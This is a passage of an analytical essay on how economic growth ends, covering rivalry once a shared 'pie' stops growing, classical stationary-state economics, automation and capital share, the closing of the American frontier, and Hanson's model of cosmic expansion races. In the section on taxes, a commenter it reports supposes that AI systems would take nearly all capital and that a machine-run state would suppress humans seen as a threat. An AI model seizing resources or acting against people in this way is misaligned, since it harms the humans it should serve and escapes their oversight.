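Suppose that B grabs. If A grabs too, it keeps sQ. If A builds, it has a smaller share of a larger pie, worth (s − k)(Q + w). Building is better for A in that period if

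Q < w(s/k − 1)

and the condition turns out to be the same if B builds. With w = 1, k = 1/8 and equal shares, the limit is 3. A pie that starts at 0.5 grows to 2.5 and then to 4.5, where it stays forever, leaving each party with 2.25. If both built once more, each would have 3.25. But a party that grabbed while the other built would have five-eighths of 5.5, or about 3.44, so neither dares to build. The 2026 version of the paper describes the level at which growth stops as inefficiently low.

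Even patient parties cannot keep cooperating once the pie is large enough. In an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs, a discount factor of 0.16 would be enough for cooperation, because a defector falls back to P in the next round. Here, a defector keeps what it took. Once it holds five-eighths of the pie, it can defend that share forever by continuing to grab, and the other party can respond only by no longer building. That threat weakens as the pie grows, because the two can never add more than 2w per period, while a grab takes a fixed fraction of the total. By Delgado-Vega and Lee's inequality, parties with a discount factor of 0.9 cannot both keep building once the pie passes 75, and the limit rises to 795 at a discount factor of 0.99.

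Patience does not help even below those limits, because the parties can see them coming. At the last step before growth stops, nobody can offer future cooperation in return for building. Whatever the parties do at that step settles their holdings for good, so patience raises the value of building and of grabbing in the same proportion. Each party therefore builds only if the one-period condition holds. When that condition fails, the step before becomes the last one, and the same reasoning repeats from 75 or 795 back to 3. Delgado-Vega and Lee show that the stopping point is the same even if one party is more patient than the other, as an AI system might be.

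Inequality can keep growth going for longer, because a party with a large share gets most of whatever it builds. With a pie of 3.5 and equal shares, growth has already stopped. If A instead owns seven-eighths, A keeps building while B grabs, and the pie reaches 5.5 before A stops too. By then A's share has fallen to five-eighths, so A's holding has risen only from 3.1 to 3.4, while B's has risen from 0.4 to 2.1. The economist Mancur Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small. The pie grows more slowly than it would with two builders, so whether inequality raises the combined payoff depends on how patient the parties are. The poorer party would not agree to create this inequality by giving up part of its share, since it would end up worse off.

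Delgado-Vega and Lee prove that their result still holds if something outside the parties' control caps the pie, as a finite endowment would. With a cap of 100, the equal parties in the example would still stop at 4.5. Knowing that growth must end at 100 only gives them another point from which to reason backward. A cap matters only if the pie reaches it before the parties would have stopped. Rivals in this model could therefore stop expanding with most of the endowment unclaimed.

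### Why the models disagree

In the repeated game, the temptation to defect grows at the same rate as the reward for cooperating, so the size of the total does not affect whether parties cooperate. In Delgado-Vega and Lee's model, the amount a party can seize grows with the pie, while the amount it can add stays fixed. Rearranging their condition shows that a party builds only if w/Q, the percentage by which it can enlarge the pie, is greater than k/(s − k). A large pie therefore favors seizing over building, because a fixed addition is a small percentage of it.

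Delgado-Vega and Lee find that growth could continue forever if each party could instead add a high enough fixed percentage. With k = 1/8, equal shares and a discount factor of 0.9, the two parties together would need to add about 2.1 percent per period. If a period is one year, an expanding civilization's growth rate of 3/t would drop below that after about 140 years. Parties who foresaw this would have the same reason to stop cooperating early.

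The model also assumes that the parties share whatever either builds, in proportion to their holdings. That describes a joint research program better than a race for galaxies, in which each party keeps what it settles. A party that kept everything it built would have more reason to build. In the example, it would keep building until the pie was more than twice as large, but it would still stop eventually.

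The evidence does not clearly favor either model. Delgado-Vega and Lee note that cigarette advertising mostly raised demand for the whole industry between 1914 and 1940, while the market was taking off, and shifted to taking rivals' customers in the 1960s. This fits their model, but a mature market is both large and slow-growing, so it fits the repeated game too. Data on protest movements make it easier to separate the effect of size from that of slow growth. The sociologists Sarah Soule and Brayden King studied peace, women's and environmental groups in New York State from 1960 to 1986. Contrary to their hypothesis, they found that tactics associated with competition for resources were more common when resources were plentiful. But plentiful money may also have attracted more groups, which would make cooperation harder for a different reason. Among countries, having too little may be the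 danger. *Social Conflict and Growth* models why poor countries invest less. In its model, low wealth can lead to stagnation because redistribution weakens the incentive to accumulate.

The models also differ in what conflict costs. Mutual defection in the repeated game reduces each party's payoff from R to P in every later round, and the fear of this is what sustains cooperation. In Delgado-Vega and Lee's model, conflict is a stalemate that destroys nothing, and its only cost is the growth that the parties give up. When they let conflict destroy a fraction of the pie in each period, they can guarantee that growth halts only if that fraction is below

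k(1 − b)/(b + (1 − b)k)

This is about 1.4 percent for k = 1/8 and b = 0.9, and 0.13 percent for b = 0.99. If conflict destroys much more than this, sufficiently patient parties can keep cooperating to avoid it, though the model does not guarantee that they will. Real wars usually destroy much more than 1 percent of what is at stake, so the claim that patience is useless applies mainly to lawsuits, lobbying and other disputes that leave the prize intact.

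Whether cooperation lasts also depends on k, the share of the pie a party can take before the other responds. Halving k to 1/16 raises the limit in the example from 3 to 7, so parties stuck at 4.5 would both gain from a rule that made grabbing harder. Delgado-Vega and Lee expect parties in that position to accept such a rule, but parties who are still building may not both benefit from it. A lower k only postpones the end of growth unless k keeps falling as the pie grows. It has to fall faster than 1/√Q, because at that rate the amount within reach, kQ, still increases without limit. If a party could never seize more than a fixed number of galaxies per period, kQ would stay constant. Two equal parties would then keep building at any size, as long as each could build somewhat more than twice what it could seize.

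In an example by Delgado-Vega and Lee, parties can divide their effort between building and defense, but cooperation still breaks down once the pie is large enough. Shares also become insecure if one party suddenly becomes much stronger. Powell (2006) argues that large, rapid shifts in power can lead to war because they undermine the parties' commitments. Uneven expansion could cause such shifts. Saturation would remove that cause, although a new weapon could still have the same effect.

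In Delgado-Vega and Lee's model, a grab succeeds only against a party that is building. At saturation there is nothing left to build, so each party can guard its share all the time without giving up growth. The "perpetual conflict" they predict would then leave each party with what it would have had in peace, if guarding used no resources and neither side found a way through the other's defenses.

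## The classical stationary state: comfort or strife

If guarding a share takes few resources, the parties at saturation could each live in peace on what they hold. Economists of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries argued about how well people would live in a similar condition, which they called the stationary state, where capital and population no longer grow. They expected it to arrive on Earth because good farmland was limited. They disagreed mostly about population and ownership. The debate has recently returned as a dispute over who will receive the income once machines can do all the work.

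### Why Smith thought growth kept wages up

Adam Smith's *Of the Causes of Improvement in the productive Powers of Labour* (1776) describes wages as set by a bargain between unequal parties. Employers are few, so they can easily agree to keep pay down. In a dispute they could live on their savings for a year or two, while many workers could not last a week. When growth raises the demand for labor every year, employers run short of workers and break their agreement by bidding against each other. A common laborer earned the equivalent of 24 pence a day in New York and 18 in London, although England was a much richer country. Smith concluded that wages depend on how fast wealth is growing, not on how much there is.

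Once growth stops, workers have to compete for jobs. The same capital employs the same number of people each year, the workers' children more than fill the vacancies, and wages fall until they barely support a family. Adam Smith wrote that life for laborers is "hard in the stationary, and miserable in the declining state." His example of a stationary economy was China, which he believed had stopped growing before Marco Polo's visit.

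Most owners of capital would not do well either. In *Of the Profits of Stock*, a later chapter of the same book, Smith argues that in a country with all the capital it could use, competition would push profits as low as wages. Interest would be so low that only the very rich could live on it. He thought Holland was close to this point, since its government could borrow at 2 percent. In China, however, interest was said to be 12 percent, which Smith blamed on officials who plundered small owners and so left trade to the rich. A stationary economy could therefore be very profitable for a few people if they alone had secure property.

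### Fixed land and rising rent

Thomas Malthus's *Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798) gave the best-known account of why wages would fall back. Population can keep doubling, but food production on limited land cannot, so the population grows until hunger, disease or later marriage stops it. David Ricardo then worked out who would gain as farmers moved onto worse land.

Ricardo (1817), in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, defines rent as the payment for land itself, apart from any buildings or drainage. Nobody pays rent while good land is plentiful, because anyone can farm an equally good plot for nothing. Suppose that, after feeding the workers, the best plot yields 100 quarters of grain (a quarter is eight bushels), and that the same labor and capital yield 90 on the next plot, then 80, then 70. When the population grows enough to need the second plot, a farmer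 does equally well by working it for free or by paying 10 quarters to use the first. The owner of the first plot can therefore charge 10. In general, a plot that yields y earns a rent of

y − m

where m is the yield of the worst plot in use.

| Plots in use | Total yield | Rent on plot 1 | Rent on plot 2 | Rent on plot 3 | Total rent | Rent as share of yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | – | – | 0 | 0% |
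| 2 | 190 | 10 | 0 | – | 10 | 5% |
| 3 | 270 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 30 | 11% |
| 4 | 340 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 60 | 18% |

The owner of plot 1 does nothing to earn the increase from 0 to 30. Every farmer ends up with 70 quarters, whichever plot he works.

In *On Profits*, a later chapter, Ricardo brings in wages. Ten men on the best land grow 180 quarters, which the landowner, the farmer and the laborers divide. The table shows how the division changes as farming spreads to worse land.

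| Yield of the worst plot in use | Rent | Profit | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 0 | 120 | 60 |
| 160 | 20 | 103.4 | 56.6 |
| 140 | 40 | 86.7 | 53.3 |
| 36 | 144 | 0 | 36 |

The laborers live no worse in the last row than in the first. Ricardo assumes that each man's pay always buys three quarters of grain a year and £12 worth of other goods. Wages shrink in the table only because grain rises in price relative to the other goods. The farmer's profit falls from two-thirds of the crop to nothing. Since nobody invests without hope of a return, Ricardo expected accumulation to stop long before the last row. By then, almost everything left after wages would belong to landowners and to those who collected tithes and taxes.

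In a growing economy, someone without land can get rich by saving and investing. In Ricardo's stationary state, saving earns almost nothing and wages cover only a fixed standard of living, so a person's income depends mainly on what they already own. People who want more have to dispute the ownership of land or the taxes on it.

Landowners also benefit from scarcity. Ricardo considers an improvement that adds 25 quarters to each yield in the first table. Three plots now produce 345 quarters, more than the 340 that four produced before, so farmers abandon the fourth and total rent drops from 60 to 30. Rent recovers only if the population grows enough to need the fourth plot again. Similarly, the owners of stars could lose from a discovery that let everyone else do the same computing with less energy, unless people responded by computing more.

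Malthus (1815), in *The Nature of Rent*, quotes the French economist Jean-Baptiste Say as saying that luckily nobody can claim to own the wind and the sun. At saturation, every sun would have an owner. In Ricardo's theory, the worst land in use earns no rent because similar land is still free. No galaxies would still be free at saturation, so even the poorest galaxy could earn rent if anyone wanted more than they had.

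### What Mill's comfortable version assumes

Mill, in *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848), agreed that growth had to end but not that workers would then be poor. He pointed out that earlier economists had assumed constant population growth. If workers had fewer children, they could protect their standard of living as well without growth as with it. Restraint might even come more easily, because everybody could see that a new worker would find a job only by replacing an old one. Mill disliked "the trampling, crushing, elbowing, and treading on each other's heels" of a growing economy, and he thought the stationary state could be a considerable improvement.

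He made this depend on several conditions:

- People choose to keep the population constant, so that hunger does not have to do it.
- Many people own property. They keep what they earn by their own work, but the law limits what anyone can receive by gift or inheritance to enough for "a moderate independence."
- Once nobody is poor, "no one desires to be richer."
- Nobody has reason to fear that others will push them back down.
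- Technology keeps improving, and people use it to work less instead of producing more.

The condition about fear is hard for a single country to meet. Mill warned that a nation could not safely fall much behind its neighbors in wealth, so a country that stopped growing while its rivals continued would be in danger. Saturation reduces this danger because everyone stops growing at about the same time, and nobody can outgrow the others by peaceful means.

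The conditions on population and inheritance would be harder to meet with AI systems than with humans. An AI system that can copy itself could multiply faster than any human population, and a crowded job market would not necessarily stop it. A limit on inheritance breaks up large fortunes only when their owners die, and an AI system may never die. Mill had another possible remedy in *On Rent*, a chapter of the same book. He described landowners as the only large class that claims a share of output for owning something nobody produced. He called this a natural monopoly, which the community could regulate or even hold in trust for everyone.

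### Whether Japan supports Mill

Japan is probably the best modern example of a rich country that has nearly stopped growing. Its economy has grown by less than 1 percent a year on average since the early 1990s, and its population has been falling since about 2010. This has not led to serious strife. Japan still has one of the world's lowest murder rates and one of its longest life expectancies, and unemployment has stayed low by the standards of rich countries.

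Japan's experience supports Mill only up to a point. Output per person still rose by roughly a quarter over three decades, partly because Japanese firms could sell to faster-growing economies and adopt technology developed abroad. The government also borrowed until its gross debt was more than twice annual output, which postponed much of the argument over who would pay for pensions and health care. A civilization at saturation would have no growing neighbors to sell to, and nobody could repay a loan out of future growth.

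Japan has also had some disputes over shares. Many people who left school during the slump of the 1990s could find only insecure, badly paid jobs. In the upper-house election of July 2025, Sanseito, a party hostile to immigration that campaigned on the slogan "Japanese First," won 14 seats. Japan is good evidence that decades of very slow growth need not ruin a rich and orderly society whose population is shrinking, but it is much weaker evidence about a society with no growth at all.

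### Having enough and having more than others

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), Keynes took up Mill's hope in the middle of a depression. He predicted that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times higher within a century. He thought that if there were no important wars or increase in population, humanity would by then have solved its economic problem, the struggle for subsistence. People might work 15 hours a week, mostly out of habit, and regard the love of money as a kind of illness.

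Keynes distinguished needs that people feel whatever others have, such as hunger, from the need to be superior to others. He accepted that the desire for superiority might be insatiable but did not expect it to dominate. Incomes have since risen about as much as he predicted, but working hours have fallen much less than he expected. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* attributes this to distribution, arguing that the well-off took most of the productivity gains after the 1980s, when hours stopped falling.

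Keynes also expected some people to go on chasing wealth because they cared more about the distant future than about their own lives. He granted that accumulating wealth for others would remain reasonable after accumulating it for oneself no longer was. A party that wants to create as many happy lives as possible fits this description. It has linear returns to wealth, so it would never reach Keynes's point of having enough.

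The economist Herman Daly wanted societies to choose to stop growing. Daly (2008), in *Towards a Steady State Economy*, follows Mill in defining a steady state by constant population and constant capital, and adds that the economy must use resources no faster than nature can renew them and absorb the waste. He distinguishes this from a growth economy that has failed to grow, comparing the steady state to a helicopter, which is designed to hover, and the failed growth economy to an airplane, which crashes if it tries. A society that has promised its citizens rising incomes may do badly when growth stops, even if one with different institutions could manage. In an earlier article, Daly called the invention of such institutions the big question for the sciences.

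Daly's proposals directly address Ricardo's problem. In his *Ten Point Policy Summary for Steady-State Economy*, governments would cap the use of basic resources and auction the permits, so that the public receives the rent from scarcity and can redistribute it. He also wants to limit income inequality, with a minimum income for everyone. These measures need a government that can enforce them on the owners. Daly's steady state also relies on nature to renew what people use, but the fuel inside stars doesn't renew itself.

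The economist Fred Hirsch thought that even a very rich society would go on quarreling. *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, a chapter of his *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), describes what he called positional goods, which people value because they are scarce, such as social distinction, exclusive access and positions of leadership. Growth cannot put everyone in the top tenth, even if it can give everyone a car. Hirsch thought people would spend a larger share of their income on positional goods as they became richer, so growth would satisfy them less and less.

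Gershuny (1978), in *Standing on each other's shoulders?*, calls it a fallacy that growth only raises the price of scarce positional goods. Lee (2016), in *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth*, objects that Hirsch uses the term "positional goods" too broadly, for example by treating the spread of college education as a contest for position. Lee adds that people may have to learn to live with such contests. Nye, in *Economic Growth. Part II. Irreducible Inequality*, argues that competition for positional goods such as good locations helps spread the benefits of growth.

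The critics are right that much of growth is not positional, since curing one person's disease does not make anyone else sick. But such gains would become rare near saturation. If Benjamin Friedman is right that people care less about rank while their lives are improving, they would then care more about the contest for positional goods.

### Who gets the income after automation

Ricardo's stationary state did not arrive in the nineteenth century, partly because better farming and imported food made land less scarce. Economists now estimate that only about 5 percent of the world's income goes to the owners of natural resources. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel think AI will first shift income from workers to the owners of machines, and much later to the owners of land and other natural resources.

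Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, start from the fact that tools need workers. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so when the rich accumulate more capital, its return falls and wages rise. This effect has kept capital's share of income in developed countries between 20 and 40 percent. If robots can do all the work, additional capital no longer needs workers, and capital's share can rise toward 100 percent.

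Income would then be at least as unequal as the ownership of capital. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. Ownership of the companies that would gain most from automation is even more concentrated. Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95 even if everyone saved the same fraction and earned the same return. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If some people kept saving more than others, inequality would keep rising, and the most patient investors' descendants could end up "controlling all the galaxies," as Patel puts it.

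Trammell and Patel presume that natural resources' share of income will eventually rise to 100 percent, as technology matures and people fill the world with solar panels and robot factories. Competition would drive this rise, because anyone with enough matter and energy could build another robot, so the price of a robot would fall toward the cost of the matter and energy in it. The owners of those resources would receive what was left, like Ricardo's landowners.

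#### Whether people would still pay for human work

One objection is that people will always want some things from other people, such as live music or sport, and that human labor will stay scarce while machines multiply. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell shows that even a mild preference of this kind could be enough. Let K be the machine-made goods and L the human-made goods that a person consumes, and let their value to that person be

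u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Machine-made goods can add up to 10 units of value and human-made goods only 1. But if L stays at 1 while K grows, each additional machine-made good soon adds almost no value. Prices depend on the value of the last unit consumed, so labor would receive 9 percent of spending when K is 1, 52 percent when K is 5, and 99 percent when K is 10.

Trammell still expects labor's share to fall toward zero, because many things other than human labor will stay scarce or keep their value. Natural resources are one example, and weapons are another, because their value depends on how many the other side has. If the larger force always wins, military spending could take a growing share of income indefinitely. Someone who wants to create happy artificial minds can also always use more capital, and one such person could in principle drive labor's share to zero. Human entertainment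 will have to compete for people's time with ever better alternatives. New products also keep appearing. Although nobody else can sell Coca-Cola's original drink, its share of US soda sales has fallen from more than half in 1940 to less than a fifth today.

The argument from new products may weaken near saturation, if there is little left to invent. The arguments from scarce resources and weapons would become stronger. But a tiny share of income would not necessarily mean poverty. Trammell thinks wages could rise even as labor's share vanished, though they could also fall to zero. The endowment is so large that a millionth of it could make everyone rich, but that share would give them little say over the rest.

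#### Taxes and the power to collect them

Trammell and Patel propose a worldwide progressive tax on capital. They admit that it would slow growth and that owners would move their capital to places with lower taxes. A tax on natural resources would avoid both problems, but today it could raise no more than about 5 percent of income, because resources earn only about that much and nobody would want to own land taxed at more than it earns. Near saturation, resources would earn almost all income, so this limit would disappear. A community with the power to collect the tax could then tax resource owners heavily without slowing growth, and use the money to provide the broad distribution that Mill wanted.

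A commenter on the essay doubts that humans would have this power, or even own much. According to the commenter, AI systems would end up with nearly all the capital because they would understand new kinds of investment much better than humans. Trammell and Patel argue that people the economy no longer needs could still demand a say if they could do serious damage, for example with biological weapons. The commenter replies that such weapons mainly threaten humans, and that a state run by machines would treat a population able to use them as a danger to reduce. If so, people who depended on threats for their share would be safer agreeing on it while the economy still needed their work.

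## What happens when a frontier closes

Once nobody needs their work, people can defend their share by making threats or by leaving, as long as there is somewhere to go. Nineteenth-century America seemed to offer such a place, because settlers could get land in the West cheaply or for free. After the 1890 census, officials reported that scattered settlements had broken up the empty land so much that no frontier line remained. In *The Significance of the Frontier in American History* (1893), the historian Frederick Jackson Turner treated this announcement as the end of an era. He argued that free land, and the steady movement of settlers onto it, "explain American development."

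Turner and his followers made three claims that are easy to confuse. First, free land drew workers away from eastern cities, so employers had to pay those who stayed more. Second, the frontier acted as a "safety valve" for class conflict, because discontented workers could go west instead of fighting their employers. Third, Turner thought that frontier life made people individualistic and democratic. These claims are separate, since wages could have risen even if no discontented worker ever left, and a frontier character could outlive the frontier.

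### Whether workers could use the exit

Historians attacked the safety-valve theory in the 1930s and 1940s. They argued that city laborers were too poor to save the cost of moving and did not know how to farm. They also argued that even where land was cheap, settlers had to pay for everything else they needed to start a farm. Ferrie (1997), in *Migration to the Frontier in Mid-Nineteenth Century America*, reviews these arguments and notes that hardly anyone had measured who moved. Two researchers had searched western newspapers for the names of migrants from New England cities and found few laborers, but newspapers were unlikely to mention laborers. A 1989 study traced households through the census and found that only 9.5 percent of frontier migrants came from nonrural places. However, under 4 percent of the people in its rural sample were younger than 25, and young adults move the most.

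Ferrie traced 4,938 men from the 1850 census to the 1860 census. Of those who began east of the frontier, which he drew at 90 degrees west, 7.7 percent had crossed it by 1860. City and town dwellers made up 33 percent of the whole sample but only 24 percent of the migrants, so the critics were right about city and town dwellers in general. But laborers from cities of 10,000 or more were 2.7 percentage points more likely to go west than rural craftsmen and white-collar workers of similar age and circumstances. This result is fragile because Ferrie's sample contains only 24 such migrants.

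By his estimate, moving to the frontier raised the growth of a man's real estate wealth by about 45 percent. The men who moved would have done worse than average wherever they lived, as one would expect if the frontier was an escape for people with poor prospects. A smaller sample suggests that moving there soon became less attractive.

| Men from eastern cities | 1850s | 1860s |
|---|---|---|
| Share who moved to the frontier | 9.3% | 5.4% |
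| Average change in real estate, movers | +$650 | −$596 |
| Average change in real estate, stayers | +$2,061 | +$1,908 |
| Number of movers | 20 | 16 |

In the 1850s, the movers began with an average of $30 in real estate, so $650 was a large gain. Movers in the 1860s lost money, even though the Homestead Act of 1862 had begun giving settlers free land. The Civil War disrupted migration, and settlement was reaching drier prairie. The 1860s sample also comes from only three counties near New York City. If the drop is real, moving to the frontier was becoming less valuable about 25 years before the frontier officially closed. *In Support of the Turner Hypothesis for the 19th Century American West* (2018) provides some contrary evidence for the later period, reporting that nutrition on the Central Plains improved in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

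By the early 1960s, economists had found an argument that the frontier raised eastern wages even if no city workers moved west. A farmer's son from Ohio who settles in Iowa is not looking for a job in Cincinnati, so workers there face less competition. Western expansion must therefore have kept eastern wages higher, unless the two regions had completely separate markets for both labor and goods. Ferrie says this view largely won the debate.

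The argument is sound, but it shows only the direction of the effect. Higher wages also attracted immigrants from Europe, who competed for the same jobs, and cheap western grain drove some eastern farmers into the cities. The gain to workers may therefore have been small. It also differs from the benefit the safety-valve theory predicted, because a worker who earns a little more without knowing why does not necessarily feel free to leave.

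### Whether the closing caused labor conflict

American labor conflict was severe in the years around 1890, but its timing only partly fits the safety-valve theory. Steelworkers fought company guards at Homestead, Pennsylvania, in 1892, and a dispute at the Pullman railroad car company stopped much of the country's rail traffic in 1894, both after the frontier had closed. But the great railroad strike of 1877 and the wave of strikes in 1886 came while it was still open. Free land also did not run out in 1890, since settlers claimed more land under the Homestead Act after that date than before it.

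Defenders of the theory could reply that moving to the frontier had been becoming a worse option since the 1860s, as Ferrie's small sample suggests, or that people reacted to the closing before it happened. Wrobel's *The Closing Gates of Democracy* documents that Americans were already anxious about the end of free land before Turner wrote his essay.

Industrialization still looks like the better explanation for the disputes. The number of American manufacturing workers more than doubled between 1870 and 1900, and many worked for companies large enough to cut thousands of people's wages at once. Britain and Germany also had major strikes in 1889, on the London docks and in the Ruhr coalfields, and neither country had just lost a frontier at home. The loss of free land may have made American disputes somewhat worse, but most of them would probably have happened even if the country had industrialized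 as fast with its frontier still open.

### Attitudes that outlast the frontier

The claim about character has better evidence. In *Frontier Culture*, Bazzi, Fiszbein and Gebresilasse (2020) tracked the frontier line from 1790 to 1890 and calculated each US county's "total frontier experience", the time it had spent near the line while thinly settled. They measured past individualism partly by how often parents gave their children unusual names. Frontier counties were more individualistic at the time. Long after the frontier closed, people in counties with more frontier experience were still more individualistic and more opposed to redistribution. This was true in both cities and the countryside, and in both the South and the North.

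Bazzi and colleagues also tried to rule out other features of these counties as the explanation. The frontier moved west faster when more immigrants were arriving in the country, so national immigration affected how long a county stayed on the frontier for reasons that had little to do with the county itself. The differences in attitudes remained when the researchers used only this source of variation in time on the frontier. They think that individualists were more likely to move west, and that self-reliance was then an advantage there because effort could make a settler rich.

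*On the Frontier Thesis* recounts historians' criticism of the study. Turner's thesis itself has long been out of favor with many historians, and one good reason is that "free land" was usually land from which Native Americans had been driven. That objection concerns how the land came to be free and does not disprove the difference between counties.

The persistence of these attitudes could make the end of growth harder to manage. Chinoy and colleagues found that people who see wealth as zero-sum want more redistribution. Frontier settlers had reason not to see wealth that way, because a poor man could get land without taking it from a neighboring farmer. Their descendants kept this attitude after the land was gone. At saturation, people with a similar history might still expect the poor to claim new resources rather than receive a share of existing ones. The culture may also have lasting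 benefits. *Individualistic culture increases economic mobility in the United States* (2021) links the individualism of former frontier areas to greater economic mobility today.

### Who was allowed to claim the land

Like the United States, most independent countries in the Americas still had a frontier in 1850. *The Myth of the Frontier* (García-Jimeno and Robinson, 2011) estimates that 72.5 percent of the United States was frontier that year, compared with at least 75 percent of Brazil and 100 percent of Uruguay. Only Haiti and El Salvador clearly had none. If open land were enough to produce equality and democracy, most of Latin America should have had them too.

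García-Jimeno and Robinson argue that the effect of a frontier depends on who hands out the land. The Homestead Act offered 160 acres to almost any settler who would live on the land and farm it for five years. Costa Rica and Colombia had roughly similar laws and enforced them. Elsewhere in Latin America, the people in power mostly gave the land to themselves and their allies. In Argentina, local elites abused settlers, and officials broke promises to them. This kind of frontier helps rulers stay in power, because they can use land to reward supporters.

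To test this, the two economists compared 21 countries, each scored from 1 to 7 on how far other institutions limited the ruler's power in 1850. Their regression predicts income per person in 2007 from the size of the frontier, this score, and the product of the two. The table shows what the regression implies for a country whose frontier was larger by 10 percent of its territory.

| Limits on the ruler in 1850 | Countries with this score | Difference in income per person, 2007 |
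|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | Nine of the 21 | about −$200 |
| 3 | Costa Rica and Colombia, among others | about +$2,200 |
| 7 (strongest) | United States and Canada | about +$6,900 |

The loss in the first row is too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size. The steep rise depends heavily on the United States and Canada, which differ from the other countries in many ways. García-Jimeno and Robinson call their findings tentative, and the results for democracy are mixed. Between 1900 and 2007, a larger frontier was associated with more democracy, especially where rulers' power had been limited in 1850, but in the years after 1950 those early limits made no difference to the association. Still, the history of who got the land supports their main point. Billions of unclaimed galaxies would do little for a weaker party if a stronger one could decide who settled them.

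### What the option of leaving is worth

Suppose that two parties can produce 100 units a year by working together. On its own, the stronger party could produce z and the weaker party w. In a standard solution to this kind of bargain, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, each side gets what it could have had alone plus half of the gain from cooperating. The weaker party therefore receives

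w + (100 − w − z)/2

Suppose two parties can produce 100 together, and each gets what it could produce alone plus half of the remainder. If each could produce 40 alone, each gets 50. If the frontier then closes and the weaker party could produce only 10 alone, its share falls to 35, even though it never intended to leave. In other bargaining models, the option to leave matters only if it is better than the current deal, because a threat to leave for something worse is not believable. In those models, a party already getting 50 would lose nothing from the closing if it could have gotten only 40 elsewhere.

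The threat to leave also loses force when the stronger party no longer needs the weaker one. If AI systems could produce 95 of the 100 units without human help and the humans could produce 4 elsewhere, Nash's formula would give the humans 4.5, only 0.5 more than they could get by leaving. Being able to leave would keep them from receiving less than 4, but it would give them almost no power to demand more.

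AI systems could probably use such an exit more easily than humans. Accelerating one metric ton to half the speed of light takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ joules, which is more than a week of humanity's present energy use. A small craft carrying software and the machinery to build more might be light enough. A ship with living passengers could need 100,000 tons of shielding, farms and housing. Accelerating it would take more than 2,000 years of present energy use, not counting the fuel to stop. Humans who became software or traveled as frozen embryos would avoid much of this energy use. Leaving also has to suit the party's goals, since a distant galaxy is useful to someone who wants to create happy lives anywhere, but not to someone who wants to go on living near Earth.

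For most people, the exit would close long before the outer edge stopped moving. Suppose that a civilization fills a sphere of radius r, and that only those within a distance d of its edge can easily reach unclaimed stars. The share of the territory that lies this close is

1 − (1 − d/r)³

which is about 3d/r when the sphere is large. With d at 1,000 light-years, the share is 27 percent when the radius is 10,000 light-years, 0.3 percent at a million, and 0.0003 percent at a billion. Everyone else has to chase the frontier. A ship that travels at 90 percent of light speed and starts 100,000 light-years behind a frontier moving at 80 percent needs a million years to catch it. At equal speeds it never does.

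Distance had a milder effect of the same kind in America. Ferrie's estimates imply that a man in New York City was roughly 8 to 11 percentage points less likely to move to the frontier than a similar man living just east of it. New Yorkers could still reach the frontier by train, but people on Earth and in the other old settlements of an interstellar civilization would have to settle their disputes for tens of billions of years without a frontier they could reach, while others were still claiming new galaxies.

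### Why an open frontier rewards waste

An open frontier can also cause conflict, because whatever nobody owns goes to whoever gets there first. Suppose two rivals set out from the same place, one at 98 percent of light speed and the other a year later at 99 percent. The slower one stays ahead for only 97 light-years, and after that the faster one reaches every star first. Going from 98 to 99 percent takes 51 percent more energy for each ton of spacecraft. If both rivals use the extra energy, neither gains on the other, and together they can reach only 3 percent more territory in a given time.

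Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, works out where such a race would lead. In his model, colonies grow at "oases," such as stars, and then launch "seeds" toward new ones. A colony that has grown for a time s has resources R(s). Each seed costs C to launch, and for every A seeds launched, one survives the journey. The number of new colonies that each colony founds is therefore

G = R(s)/(C × A)

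If colonies at the leading edge have a G of 2, their numbers double with each generation. Some of them could launch a little earlier, or send their seeds a little farther, and still replace themselves. Their descendants would then become the new leading edge. This continues until G is 1 and no colony can go any faster without dying out. At that point, each colony launches as many seeds as it can, perhaps a trillion, and on average only one survives.

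In the model, colonies also have a strong reason to build sturdier seeds. If the risk is the same for every light-year, halving it raises the odds of surviving the whole trip from one in a trillion to one in a million, so a colony would put up to a million times as many resources into each seed. This race can arise as long as some colonies differ from others and pass on their habits, even if no colonists are foolish or aggressive at the start. Colonies that prefer to stay and enjoy their resources fall behind.

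Hanson assumes that colonies that have fallen behind keep their ancestors' preferences, so they too would rather chase the frontier than build lasting civilizations. He compares this to a wildfire that burns the kindling but leaves the slow-burning trunks. Colonists use up whatever supports fast growth and ignore resources that would take too long to yield a return, such as most of the matter in a star. Much could remain after the frontier has passed, and slower settlers might claim it later.

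If Hanson is right, the closing of the frontier would remove a reason to waste resources, because there would be no unclaimed stars left to race for. Growth at home could delay the race. In two versions of the model, colonists do not leave in earnest until growth at home begins to slow, so the race would last from then until the free territory runs out.

The model depends on strong assumptions: nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, defending a settled one takes no extra resources, and technology no longer changes. Selection also needs many generations to work. *Space races* points out that Hanson's settlers make many short hops, whereas a civilization that sent craft directly to distant galaxies would go through few generations and could expand with limited resources. Its habits would have less time to change, though competition within it might still speed up its expansion.

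In a 1998 exchange on a mailing list, Wei Dai suggested that the pressure might apply only at the borders, leaving interior regions relatively untouched. Hanson doubted this would last long, but said someone would have to work out a model to be sure. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson wrote that our descendants' behavior would depend on how strongly they coordinated during a crucial era. Rivals who agreed early about which galaxies each would own, and could enforce the agreement, would have no reason to race. They would also have to stop their own colonies from breaking away and racing.

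Civilizations that raced to expand might remain expansionist even after the frontier closed completely. The largest holdings would belong to those that had expanded fastest, after billions of years in which selection favored expansion over everything else. In America, frontier attitudes have outlasted the frontier by more than a century. Civilizations that kept theirs would still want more territory when all of it had owners, and if attack were easy, they would take it from each other.

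## Population and elites pressing on fixed land

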